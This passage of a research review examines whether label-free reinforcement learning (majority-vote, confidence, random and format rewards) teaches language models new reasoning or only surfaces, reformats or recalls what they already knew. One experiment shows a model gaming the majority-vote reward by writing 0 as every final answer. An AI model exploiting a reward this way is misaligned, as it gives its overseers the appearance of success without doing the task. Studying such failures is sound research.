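If training only pushed the model toward the base model's most common answer to each question, the trained model could not beat the base model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found models that did beat it after training on the test questions with majority-vote rewards. The single-try accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, an easier American competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Sharpening could explain the large gains in single-try accuracy. But the trained model's average single try beat the base model's majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) on every benchmark they compared, which sharpening one question at a time cannot explain.

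Collecting more votes from the base model doesn't bring it up to the trained model's accuracy. He and colleagues, who otherwise argue for sharpening, drew up to 1,024 samples per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Its majority vote was right on 49.9% of questions with 64 samples and 50.8% with 1,024, so it had almost stopped improving. After training, the model averaged 68.1% on single tries. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the majority vote reached 37.3% and the trained model reached 48.9%. He and colleagues conclude that training let both models solve a broader range of problems.

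These percentages come from a small number of questions, probably from AMC, although He and colleagues label the test as AIME 2024. Both trained scores match the ones that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC. In that paper, the same models score much lower on AIME, at 40.2% and 15.8%. The AMC set seems to have 83 problems, since scores such as 38.6% and 53.0% correspond to 32 and 44 out of 83. The 17-point gap would then be about 14 problems, or about five if the test was AIME 2024, which has 30. In either case, the models had trained on the same questions, so the gap is not evidence about unseen ones.

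This result is still hard to explain by sharpening alone. If no question's most common answer had changed, then even with perfect accuracy on the questions the base model's majority vote got right, the model would need about 35% accuracy on the rest to average 68.1%. Sharpening would push accuracy on the rest toward zero, because their most common answers were wrong. Training therefore almost certainly changed the most common answer from wrong to right on some questions.

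Zuo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a wrong vote does less damage than it seems to. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched what a verified reward would have been. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the wrongly chosen one and correctly received a reward of 0. This is true, but it cannot explain how training corrects a wrong majority answer. Suppose that 3 of 20 rollouts share a wrong answer, 1 is correct, and the other 16 each give a different wrong answer. Then 16 of the 20 rewards are right, but the only answer with a positive reward is wrong.

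Their second explanation is that as the model improves, its majority votes become more accurate, and training on them improves it further. This doesn't explain how the first wrong votes become right, and the improvement may not last long. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), models trained with majority votes on three different problem sets improved their maj@16 on AIME 2025 early on, then largely stopped improving.

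### How little a question's own vote matters

Wilson and colleagues think that corrections come from the other questions in the batch. The weaker model described earlier forgets 1 and 60 when it counts the divisors of 60. If it usually lists the divisors of other numbers carefully, votes on those questions reward careful listing. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, careful listing becomes more likely for 60 too. The vote on 60 has the opposite effect, but it is only one vote among many. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the useful information was already in the model's answers to other questions.

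Wilson and colleagues tested how much training on one question affects a model's output on others by taking small steps along the gradients of single questions. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient did. In a toy model with separate scores for each question, a step along another question's gradient would have had no effect.

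Most of the change in a model's output on a question therefore comes from the other questions in the batch. With 8 questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for between 3% and 30% of the change, depending on the model. With 64 questions, it accounted for 0.38% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 0.18% on Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The share is thus below 1% on all three models only for batches of about 64 or more.

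These shares also understate the effect, because the measure of change grows with the square of the step. A step ten times smaller changed the output about a hundred times less, so a share of 0.38% corresponds to a push about 6% as long as the whole batch's. That is still small, and a wrong vote has little influence on the model's output for its own question.

When the majority vote is wrong on a question, training on the other questions in the batch usually still makes the correct answer more likely. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of the questions that had both right and wrong rollouts. Using a linear approximation, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the whole majority-vote update made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions. The other questions helped almost exactly as much as they would have with verified rewards.

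### Shrinkage and misdirection

Call the sum of all the gradients in a batch the *update*. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority-vote rewards, G_vote, with the update from verified rewards on the same rollouts, G_ver. Any difference comes from questions on which the vote is wrong. They split G_vote into a part along G_ver and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_ver + E⊥.

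β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the verified update that is lost when the vote replaces verified rewards. Shrinkage does little harm, since it acts like a smaller step size. The other part, E⊥, is the *misdirection*, which turns the update away from the verified direction. Its relative size, R, is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_ver.

Whether misdirection matters depends on how vectors add up. If n vectors of similar length point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only like √n, as in a random walk. If they share a direction, the sum eventually grows like n. Let ε be the fraction of the B questions with a wrong vote, and let s_e and s_g be the typical lengths of one question's error and of one question's verified gradient. Let ρ_e be the average alignment between the errors of two different questions, and ρ_g the same for the verified gradients. Then

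R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

The quantity ρ_e measures *error coherence*, the degree to which wrong rewards on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, even if most votes are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, R never falls below about ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), however large the batch.

For example, suppose the vote is wrong on 40% of questions, errors and verified gradients are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.02. With no shrinkage, the angle between the two updates would be:

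| Questions in the batch | Incoherent errors (ρ_e = 0) | Coherent errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 2,560 | 5° | 22° |

In the divisor example, errors are incoherent if the model leaves out 1 and 60 only when the number is 60, and makes unrelated mistakes on other questions. They are coherent if it leaves out 1 and the number itself on every divisor question. Voting would then reward the same mistake across the batch, and adding more divisor questions would not help.

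In practice, majority voting's errors on different questions had almost no direction in common. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between two questions' verified gradients was 0.022 where the base model's majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) For the errors, the averages in those two groups were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for random rewards.

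### The two updates on five models

Even two verified updates differ a lot when they come from different questions, because most of a question's gradient is specific to that question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split each model's questions into two halves and measured how well the verified updates on the two halves agreed. That agreement is the most one could expect from a majority-vote update. They then compared the majority-vote update on one half with the verified update on the other.

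The raw cosines depend on how many questions each half contains. To remove this dependence, the researchers divided the vote-to-verified cosine by √(YZ), where Y is the cosine between two verified updates and Z is the cosine between two majority-vote updates. The result estimates the cosine between a verified update and a majority-vote update in a very large batch, though sampling error can take it slightly above 1. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it is 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1.

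| Model | Verified with verified | Vote with verified | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

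For all five models, the data are consistent with the two updates pointing in the same direction on average. The intervals are much narrower for the Qwen models than for the Llama models, where a true angle of about 20° is still plausible.

These figures leave out the questions with no verified update, which were 92 of 256 on Qwen3-4B-Base. They include questions with no correct rollout, where a model would have the most to learn and a vote can still produce an update. With all 256 questions included, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1 (0.985), but the misdirection R in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. So the hardest questions added a lot of noise without consistently changing the direction of the average update.

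### Random errors and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues also tested error coherence directly, by corrupting verified rewards in two ways. In the first, they flipped each reward at random with probability ε. The expected reward then becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant ε. What remains is the original update multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of rewards should leave 40% of the expected update, pointing in the original direction. In the second, they flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, penalizing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. This table gives the corrected cosine with the verified update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

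| Share of rewards flipped (approximate) | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

At a 30% error rate, the length rule made the update point slightly away from the verified one, while the same number of random mistakes left its direction unchanged. This is good evidence that counting wrong rewards is a poor way to judge a label-free method. It is weaker evidence that voting can work despite a high error rate, because the vote gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of the responses in this comparison.

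Confidence rewards did worse, as the theory predicts for any reward that favors the same kind of response on every question. The update from INTUITOR's self-certainty reward had a corrected cosine of 0.95 with the verified update on Qwen3-4B-Base but only 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the latter mismatch came from response length, and controlling for length raised the cosine to 0.96. On the two Llama models, the cosine was still below 0.8 after controlling for length, which corresponds to an angle of about 40°. The strongest case for new learning therefore applies to majority voting, and only with reservations to label-free rewards in general.

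### Corrections on questions outside the training set

If learning from one question can improve answers to others, training should also correct some answers to questions the model never trained on. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards on 256 mathematics problems per step. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, drawing 64 samples for each. The base model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, or about 20%. It changed from right to wrong on 3 of the other 68.

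Some votes change by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers split the trained model's samples into two halves of 32 and compared the winners. Among 55 problems with a wrong majority in one half, 4 (about 7%) had a right majority in the other. With only 4 such cases, the ratio of real corrections to lucky ones, about three to one, is very uncertain. The overall improvement is more convincing, because luck alone should not favor right answers. Maj@64 rose by 8 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 14. Overlap with the training problems doesn't explain the corrections either, since removing the three matching or nearly matching problems the researchers found made little difference.

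He et al. found a more surprising kind of transfer, in which training that reinforced wrong answers corrected the model's answers to other problems. They took six MATH-500 problems on which the model's most confident rollout was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, using a confidence reward. Each copy became more confident in its wrong answer. But on two problems that none of the copies had trained on, the base model's greedy answers were wrong, and training on the six problems corrected them.

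These were the same two problems that the model had learned to answer correctly when it trained on them directly, so its confidence already favored the right answers. He and colleagues therefore see the result as sharpening that spreads from one problem to another. Errors canceling out across a batch cannot explain the result, because each batch contained a single problem.

In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During the first steps, one or two votes per batch were right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

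The gradient measurements suggest how this is possible. On questions with wrong majorities, Wilson and colleagues found that the majority-vote gradients shared a direction, with an average cosine of 0.009, but the errors in them did not. The gradient from a wrong vote thus seems to contain a general part that is useful on other questions and a specific part that is harmful mainly to its own question. The specific parts largely cancel in a big batch, but the general part can help other questions even without a batch to average over.

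### The assumption that fails

The theorem on repeated voting assumes a stable majority, meaning that the same answer wins every vote. He et al. checked this by training on each problem separately, so that only a problem's own votes could change its answers. In a large batch, other problems cause nearly all the change, and the stable-majority assumption fails if they lift a different answer above the initial winner. The theorem's other assumption, that each update raises the winning answer's probability, can also fail, because the other problems can lower that probability by more than the problem's own vote raises it.

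This is why the theorem doesn't rule out a trained model that beats the base model's majority vote. The theorem doesn't apply to problems outside the training set, such as the 66 in the held-out test, because training never uses votes on them.

Changes in the majority answer support the case for new learning only if they favor right answers. Hwang and colleagues also found that the initially most common answer won less often when 64 questions were trained in the same run, but they attribute this to interactions between the gradients of different questions, which have no built-in tendency toward the truth. The 13 corrections against 3 new errors are the most direct evidence that the changes do favor right answers, though the test was small.

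### What correct answers still add

If the two updates point the same way, one might expect training with and without an answer key to end in the same place. In the experiments of Wilson and colleagues it did not. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with verified rewards on the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, the gains over the base model on all of MATH-500 were:

| Measure | Majority-vote reward | Verified reward |
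|---|---|---|
| maj@1 | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| maj@64 | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Majority voting produced about 90% of the verified reward's gain in single-try accuracy, but only about a quarter of its gain in maj@64. This roughly fits the surfacing view. Most of the improvement came from making the model's single answers agree with its existing vote, and only a little from improving the vote. Using 512 problems per step instead of 256 did not clearly close the gap with the verified reward.

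Part of the reason may be that small errors add up over many steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of two different steps was 0.03, far below the 0.40 for verified updates but clearly above the 0.001 for random rewards. The accumulated error also grew slightly faster than a random walk would. Nine steps are too few to show how large this effect becomes in a long run.

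Early in training, after 10 steps, models trained on majority votes could solve about as many of the 134 hardest problems within 64 tries as models trained on rewards verified against correct labels. The two majority-vote runs had a pass@64 of 0.858 and 0.866, and the two verified-reward runs had 0.843 and 0.866. These results compare only trained models, so they don't show that either reward extended the range of problems the base model could solve.

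The corrected majorities don't show that the model learned something new either. If the base model gave the correct answer in 10% of its rollouts, a set of 64 samples would include that answer 99.9% of the time. Training that raised its share to 40%, making it the most common answer, would be elicitation of an answer the model could already produce, even though a majority vote over the base model's samples would have picked a different one.

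Label-free training rarely appears to fix problems that the base model could not solve. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on them with majority votes. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while results on 21.6% got worse. On problems that ended up wrong, the correct answer often won votes early in training and then disappeared. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the early votes on these problems and almost none by the final third of training.

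The harm varied widely between models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Yet Llama's overall accuracy on the same test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which would have been impossible if more than half of the problems had ended with only wrong answers. Many of the problems that got worse must have lost only part of their accuracy, unless the 52.1% comes from an earlier point in training. The small number of newly solved problems is harder to discount. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, but only 0.4% of the problems were newly solved.

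Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on small, fixed sets of problems, whereas Wilson and colleagues used a pool of 29,000. This difference may matter because Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model keeps returning to the same questions. They also expect voting to fail when a model makes the same mistake on many questions, as with a popular misconception. Their experiments used only mathematics problems, where the model's mistakes may be unusually varied.

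Their held-out results also come from a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and from runs of only 26 steps. Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a shared direction need not be a mathematical skill. In the verified-reward run, the share of responses with no answer that the grading program could read fell from a third at the start to about a sixth by step 8. Both rewards are zero for an unreadable answer, so both train the model to write its answer in the expected form. This may explain some of the close agreement between the two updates.

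## The case that much of the gain is format, memory or pretraining

A third view is that many of the higher test scores come from better formatting or from recalling test questions, and that some models improve under almost any reward, including a random one. The other two positions treat a higher score as a sign of better reasoning and disagree about where the improvement comes from. Most of the evidence for the third view concerns Qwen models, which researchers have used for much of the work on label-free training.

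### Answers the grader could not read

The program that grades a mathematics test usually looks for the final answer in a set place, such as a LaTeX box. Base models have had little training in following instructions about where to put an answer, so they lose marks on problems they have solved. Some also fail to stop generating text. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

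A different prompt can recover many of these points. In the same paper, adding one worked example to the prompt raised the Qwen model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that Qwen scored 19.4 points higher with a prompt unrelated to the question than with its default prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, looked for the same effect in label-free training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with confidence rewards and sorted its responses to about 495 MATH-500 problems by answer and by format:

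| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 steps, a grader that insists on the format would report 28 more problems solved, although the model gave two fewer right answers than before training. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own counts add up to 261. It seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

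The researchers think confidence rewards make words like "but" and "wait" rarer. This helps at first, because shorter responses reach the answer box before they hit the length limit. Later, the model settles on its first idea too quickly. Instruction-tuned models, which already follow the format, gained little from the same training.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, three of them about confidence rewards. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with official or standardized scores for the same model. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly measured untrained one. They used published numbers and did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also have risen under the better test setup. The comparison still shows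 that the size of many reported gains is unknown.

In Roy and colleagues' study of weak base models, majority-vote training raised the MATH-500 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 3.8% to 53.6%. Most of that gain probably came from fixing its formatting. Before training, the model scored far below the half-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, where the smaller model got 23.4%. Yet it scored 55% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 26% for the smaller model.

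*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of format by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response with something in the answer box, right or wrong. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, compared with 27.1 when the reward was for matching the majority vote and 29.1 when it was for matching the correct answer. On this model, then, format accounts for roughly half the gain from majority voting.

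### Recalling the test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that much of the gain comes from memory. They gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked how often the models wrote the rest word for word. A model that has never seen the question should almost never be able to do this.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
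|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models could complete many of the truncated questions from the older tests but none from the newer ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included the older tests, probably with solutions.

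Having seen the questions doesn't prove that recall caused the gains from training, so the researchers also built a test that no model could have seen. RandomCalculation consists of randomly generated arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals, which a model rarely gets exactly right, so the reward gives partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, it is

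r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems at a time, using expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it beat the original model's best of 16 responses. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step expressions, and these faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model. They conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards seem to work on MATH-500.

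The RandomCalculation experiment did not include ordinary majority voting or confidence rewards, so it does not test label-free training directly. Majority voting would also work poorly on this dataset, because rollouts would rarely agree on a long decimal.

The main reply is *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for tasks that a model is good at but has not memorized. One was the "Operation" part of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of its truncated questions. Qwen's score still rose from 27.2% to 53.6% with random rewards, 56.4% with majority voting, 67.2% with entropy minimization and 82.4% with correct rewards.

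Their alternative is that weak or misleading rewards work when the model already has a high pass@k on the task, whether or not it has seen the questions. This explanation fits most of their results better than contamination does. One exception is the "Counterfactual" part of KOR-Bench, which they class as equally familiar, but where voting slightly lowered both models' scores.

### Rewards decided by coin toss

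Besides rewarding format, Shao and colleagues rewarded answers by coin toss in one experiment and rewarded only a particular wrong answer in another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Training with coin-toss rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, close to the 27.1 from majority voting. A gain from majority voting on this model is therefore weak evidence that the votes taught it anything.

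Rewards other than correct ones helped less on newer questions. On AIME 2024, rewards assigned by coin toss added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, correct rewards were clearly better than the others, none of which added more than 4.5 points. The gains also depended on the model family. Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama models or for OLMo 2, a family with public training data, and sometimes made them worse. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it strongly improved the Qwen models but, with a few exceptions, did not help the others.

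Part of the explanation is a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B picked up in pretraining. In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, it reasoned partly in Python code, although nothing ran the code, so the model had to make up the output. These responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Every kind of reward made the habit more common at first. With correct rewards it later declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, but with coin-toss rewards it eventually reached 95.6% of responses. On average, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

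Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score to 64.4%, but cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2% because Llama had no skill at solving problems with Python. Code explains only part of the gain, though. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any response containing Python, rewarding wrong answers still helped just as much on MATH-500.

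Coin-toss rewards have no obvious reason to strengthen any habit, because the random advantages GRPO computes from them average zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a clipping range of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.5 when the rollouts were drawn has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. If random updates carry it above 0.6, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so the average push is downward. If it falls below 0.4, the average push is upward. A token that started at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before clipping could push it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. Tokens the model already strongly favors therefore tend to become more likely. With clipping turned off, the gains disappeared or varied by chance from run to run.

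Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good options. GRPO moved toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains in language models, because clipping's bias is too small and mainly lowers entropy. It argues that stronger models gain because they produce fewer wrong responses that random rewards could reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

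Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide evidence that neither leaked questions nor model strength fully explains the gains. They took versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training and trained each on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Random rewards began to produce large gains in some runs only after OLMo entered mid-training, a stage that uses more curated and task-focused text.

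Mao and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, to rule out differences in rollout quality. The earlier version came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training. When both learned from the later version's rollouts, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. When both learned from the earlier version's rollouts, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6.

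Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was 4.5 points, and identifying the best run required knowing the correct answers. The averages are therefore a better guide to what random rewards can do. They still show that a small amount of the right text can change how a model responds to later training.

### What a model needs before training starts

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, investigated what that earlier training has to provide. They used Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in three domains: mathematics, which is common in pretraining text; science, which is less common; and algorithmic puzzles on graphs and grids, which are rare. For each model, they kept only questions it had solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 tries.

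Most models failed when trained without an answer key. Majority voting on 1,024 questions produced lasting gains in mathematics and science only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Voting also improved Qwen2.5-3B on science for a while, but late in training the model would work out a correct answer, such as 68.4 grams, and then write 0 in the answer box. Because every rollout ended in 0, each one matched the majority and earned the full reward. Self-certainty rewards eventually led to collapse in every setting.

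The models differed in a similar way when the researchers replaced some correct labels with each model's most common wrong answer. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong, as did the Qwen models on the graph puzzles.

Rahman and colleagues also trained models on only eight questions, with correct rewards. In mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to do so and gained 29.7 points. They interpret Llama's quick rise in reward as memorization of the eight answers.

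The paper links this to *reasoning faithfulness*, meaning whether the steps in a response support its final answer, as judged by another language model. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers were much less often faithful than Qwen's. Llama's responses were also more varied, so a lack of variety was not the problem. The abstract presents faithfulness as the property that predicts success, but in science nearly all the models' correct answers were faithful, and on the graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar rates. The variety among faithful responses separated the models in all three domains, though with so few models, that pattern could partly be luck.

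The best evidence that earlier training matters comes from an attempt to make Llama succeed. Rahman and colleagues started with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the copies on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they trained the copies with majority voting, with eight questions, or with labels of which 70% were wrong.

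Under majority voting, the copies that had seen only final solutions did not improve, even after the extra mathematical text. Copies that had seen reasoning traces improved modestly without the extra text and much more with it. Combining the traces and the extra text also worked best in the tests with eight questions and with wrong labels, so Llama's earlier failure was not inherent to the model family. But the researchers had kept only reasoning traces with correct final answers, so they had still used correct answers at an earlier stage.

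Model size also matters within a single model family. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, voting raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 58.2% to 73.6% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 73.8% it reached when trained with correct answers. The half-billion-parameter version fell from 23.4% to zero. Roy and colleagues then gave the small model easy problems first, added generated problems of known difficulty, and skipped questions where none of the model's answers agreed. This raised its score to 32.8%, close to the 33.8% it reached with correct answers on the standard problems. Its collapse under ordinary voting was therefore partly due to problems that were too hard for it.

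### Earlier results that lean on Qwen

Contamination weakens some of the best evidence for new learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was among the trained models that beat the untrained model's majority vote, but it did so on tests it can partly recite. If a model has seen a question with its solution but recalls the solution in only a few rollouts, training that strengthens recall could turn a wrong majority into a right one without improving the model's reasoning.

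The same doubt applies to the corrected majorities on held-out problems. Wilson and colleagues checked for overlap with their own training problems, but this check doesn't show whether the model saw the test problems in pretraining. The test problems came from MATH-500, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports signs of memorization in Qwen3 models similar to those in Qwen2.5. The model may therefore have recalled some of the 13 corrected answers from pretraining.

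Memorization may also affect the evidence for surfacing. A memorized solution is both probable and correct, so tests of sharpening on MATH-500 may overstate how well it works on new questions. The theorem about repeated voting still holds, because it doesn't depend on why a model favors an answer.

Gains on Llama are harder to dismiss. The table shows some results from *Mirage or Method?* on MATH-500 and SynLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles that both models almost always failed before training.

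| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 40.8% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Format only | 55.3% | 31.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 37.7% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Entropy minimization | 70.8% | 38.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 21.0% |

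On MATH-500, voting and entropy minimization improved Llama's score nearly as much as correct answers did, while random and format rewards lowered it. Neither formatting nor training in itself therefore explains the improvement, and memory is an unlikely explanation because Llama could complete very few of the truncated questions. The improvement is small, though, and may not extend to other Llama models. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics with voting, whereas Lin and colleagues raised the same model's MATH-500 score by about 8 points by training on the test questions. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote and verified updates also agreed for two Llama models, so the agreement does not depend on Qwen's memory of the tests.

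The SynLogic results are harder to reconcile with the view that label-free reinforcement learning teaches a model something new. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, so reinforcement learning could clearly teach it to solve these puzzles. Rewarding majority-vote answers raised it only to 2.8%, a smaller gain than random rewards produced.

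## What counts as something the model already knew

Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the SynLogic puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%. Whether the model learned anything new depends on what it knew beforehand, which the starting score doesn't show. It might have solved 1.5% of the puzzles every time and the rest never, or it might have solved every puzzle about once in 67 tries. In the second case, a researcher who treats any answer the model sometimes gives as already known would conclude that training taught it nothing new. Part of the dispute comes from researchers applying different standards, often without naming them.

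Two hypothetical cases show how far the standards differ. A model answers a question correctly in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts on average in the first case, and in 1 of every billion in the second. In both cases, some wrong answer is more common. If each rollout has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches one half when n is about 0.693/p, which is about 693 rollouts in the first case and 693 million in the second. At 1,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 693,000 tokens and 693 billion tokens, respectively.

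| The model already knows an answer if… | Correct in 1 of 1,000 rollouts | Correct in 1 of a billion rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| it is the model's most likely answer | No | No |
| it appears within 1,024 rollouts | Probably (64% chance) | Almost certainly not (one chance in a million) |
| its probability is above zero | Yes | Yes |
| the model could work it out from what it knows | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |
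| the model's internal activations single it out | Rollouts can't show this | Rollouts can't show this |

### The model's most likely answer

The strictest standard counts only the model's most frequent answer as known. In He and colleagues' theorem on repeated voting, the model ends up always giving its initial majority answer. By this standard, a model that gives the right answer in 49% of its rollouts and the same wrong answer in the other 51% doesn't know the right answer.

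If only a model's most common answer counts as something it already knew, new knowledge is easy to find. Wilson and colleagues cite a TTRL experiment in which training on MATH-500 raised the maj@64 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4% to 85.2%. The most common answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions, and by this standard the model learned all of those answers. But the base model may already have been giving many of them regularly, since a correct answer can lose the vote by a small margin.

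### An answer found within a stated number of samples

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions on which it produces at least one verified correct response in n tries. They developed this standard to study verified rewards, but researchers can measure it directly for any kind of training.

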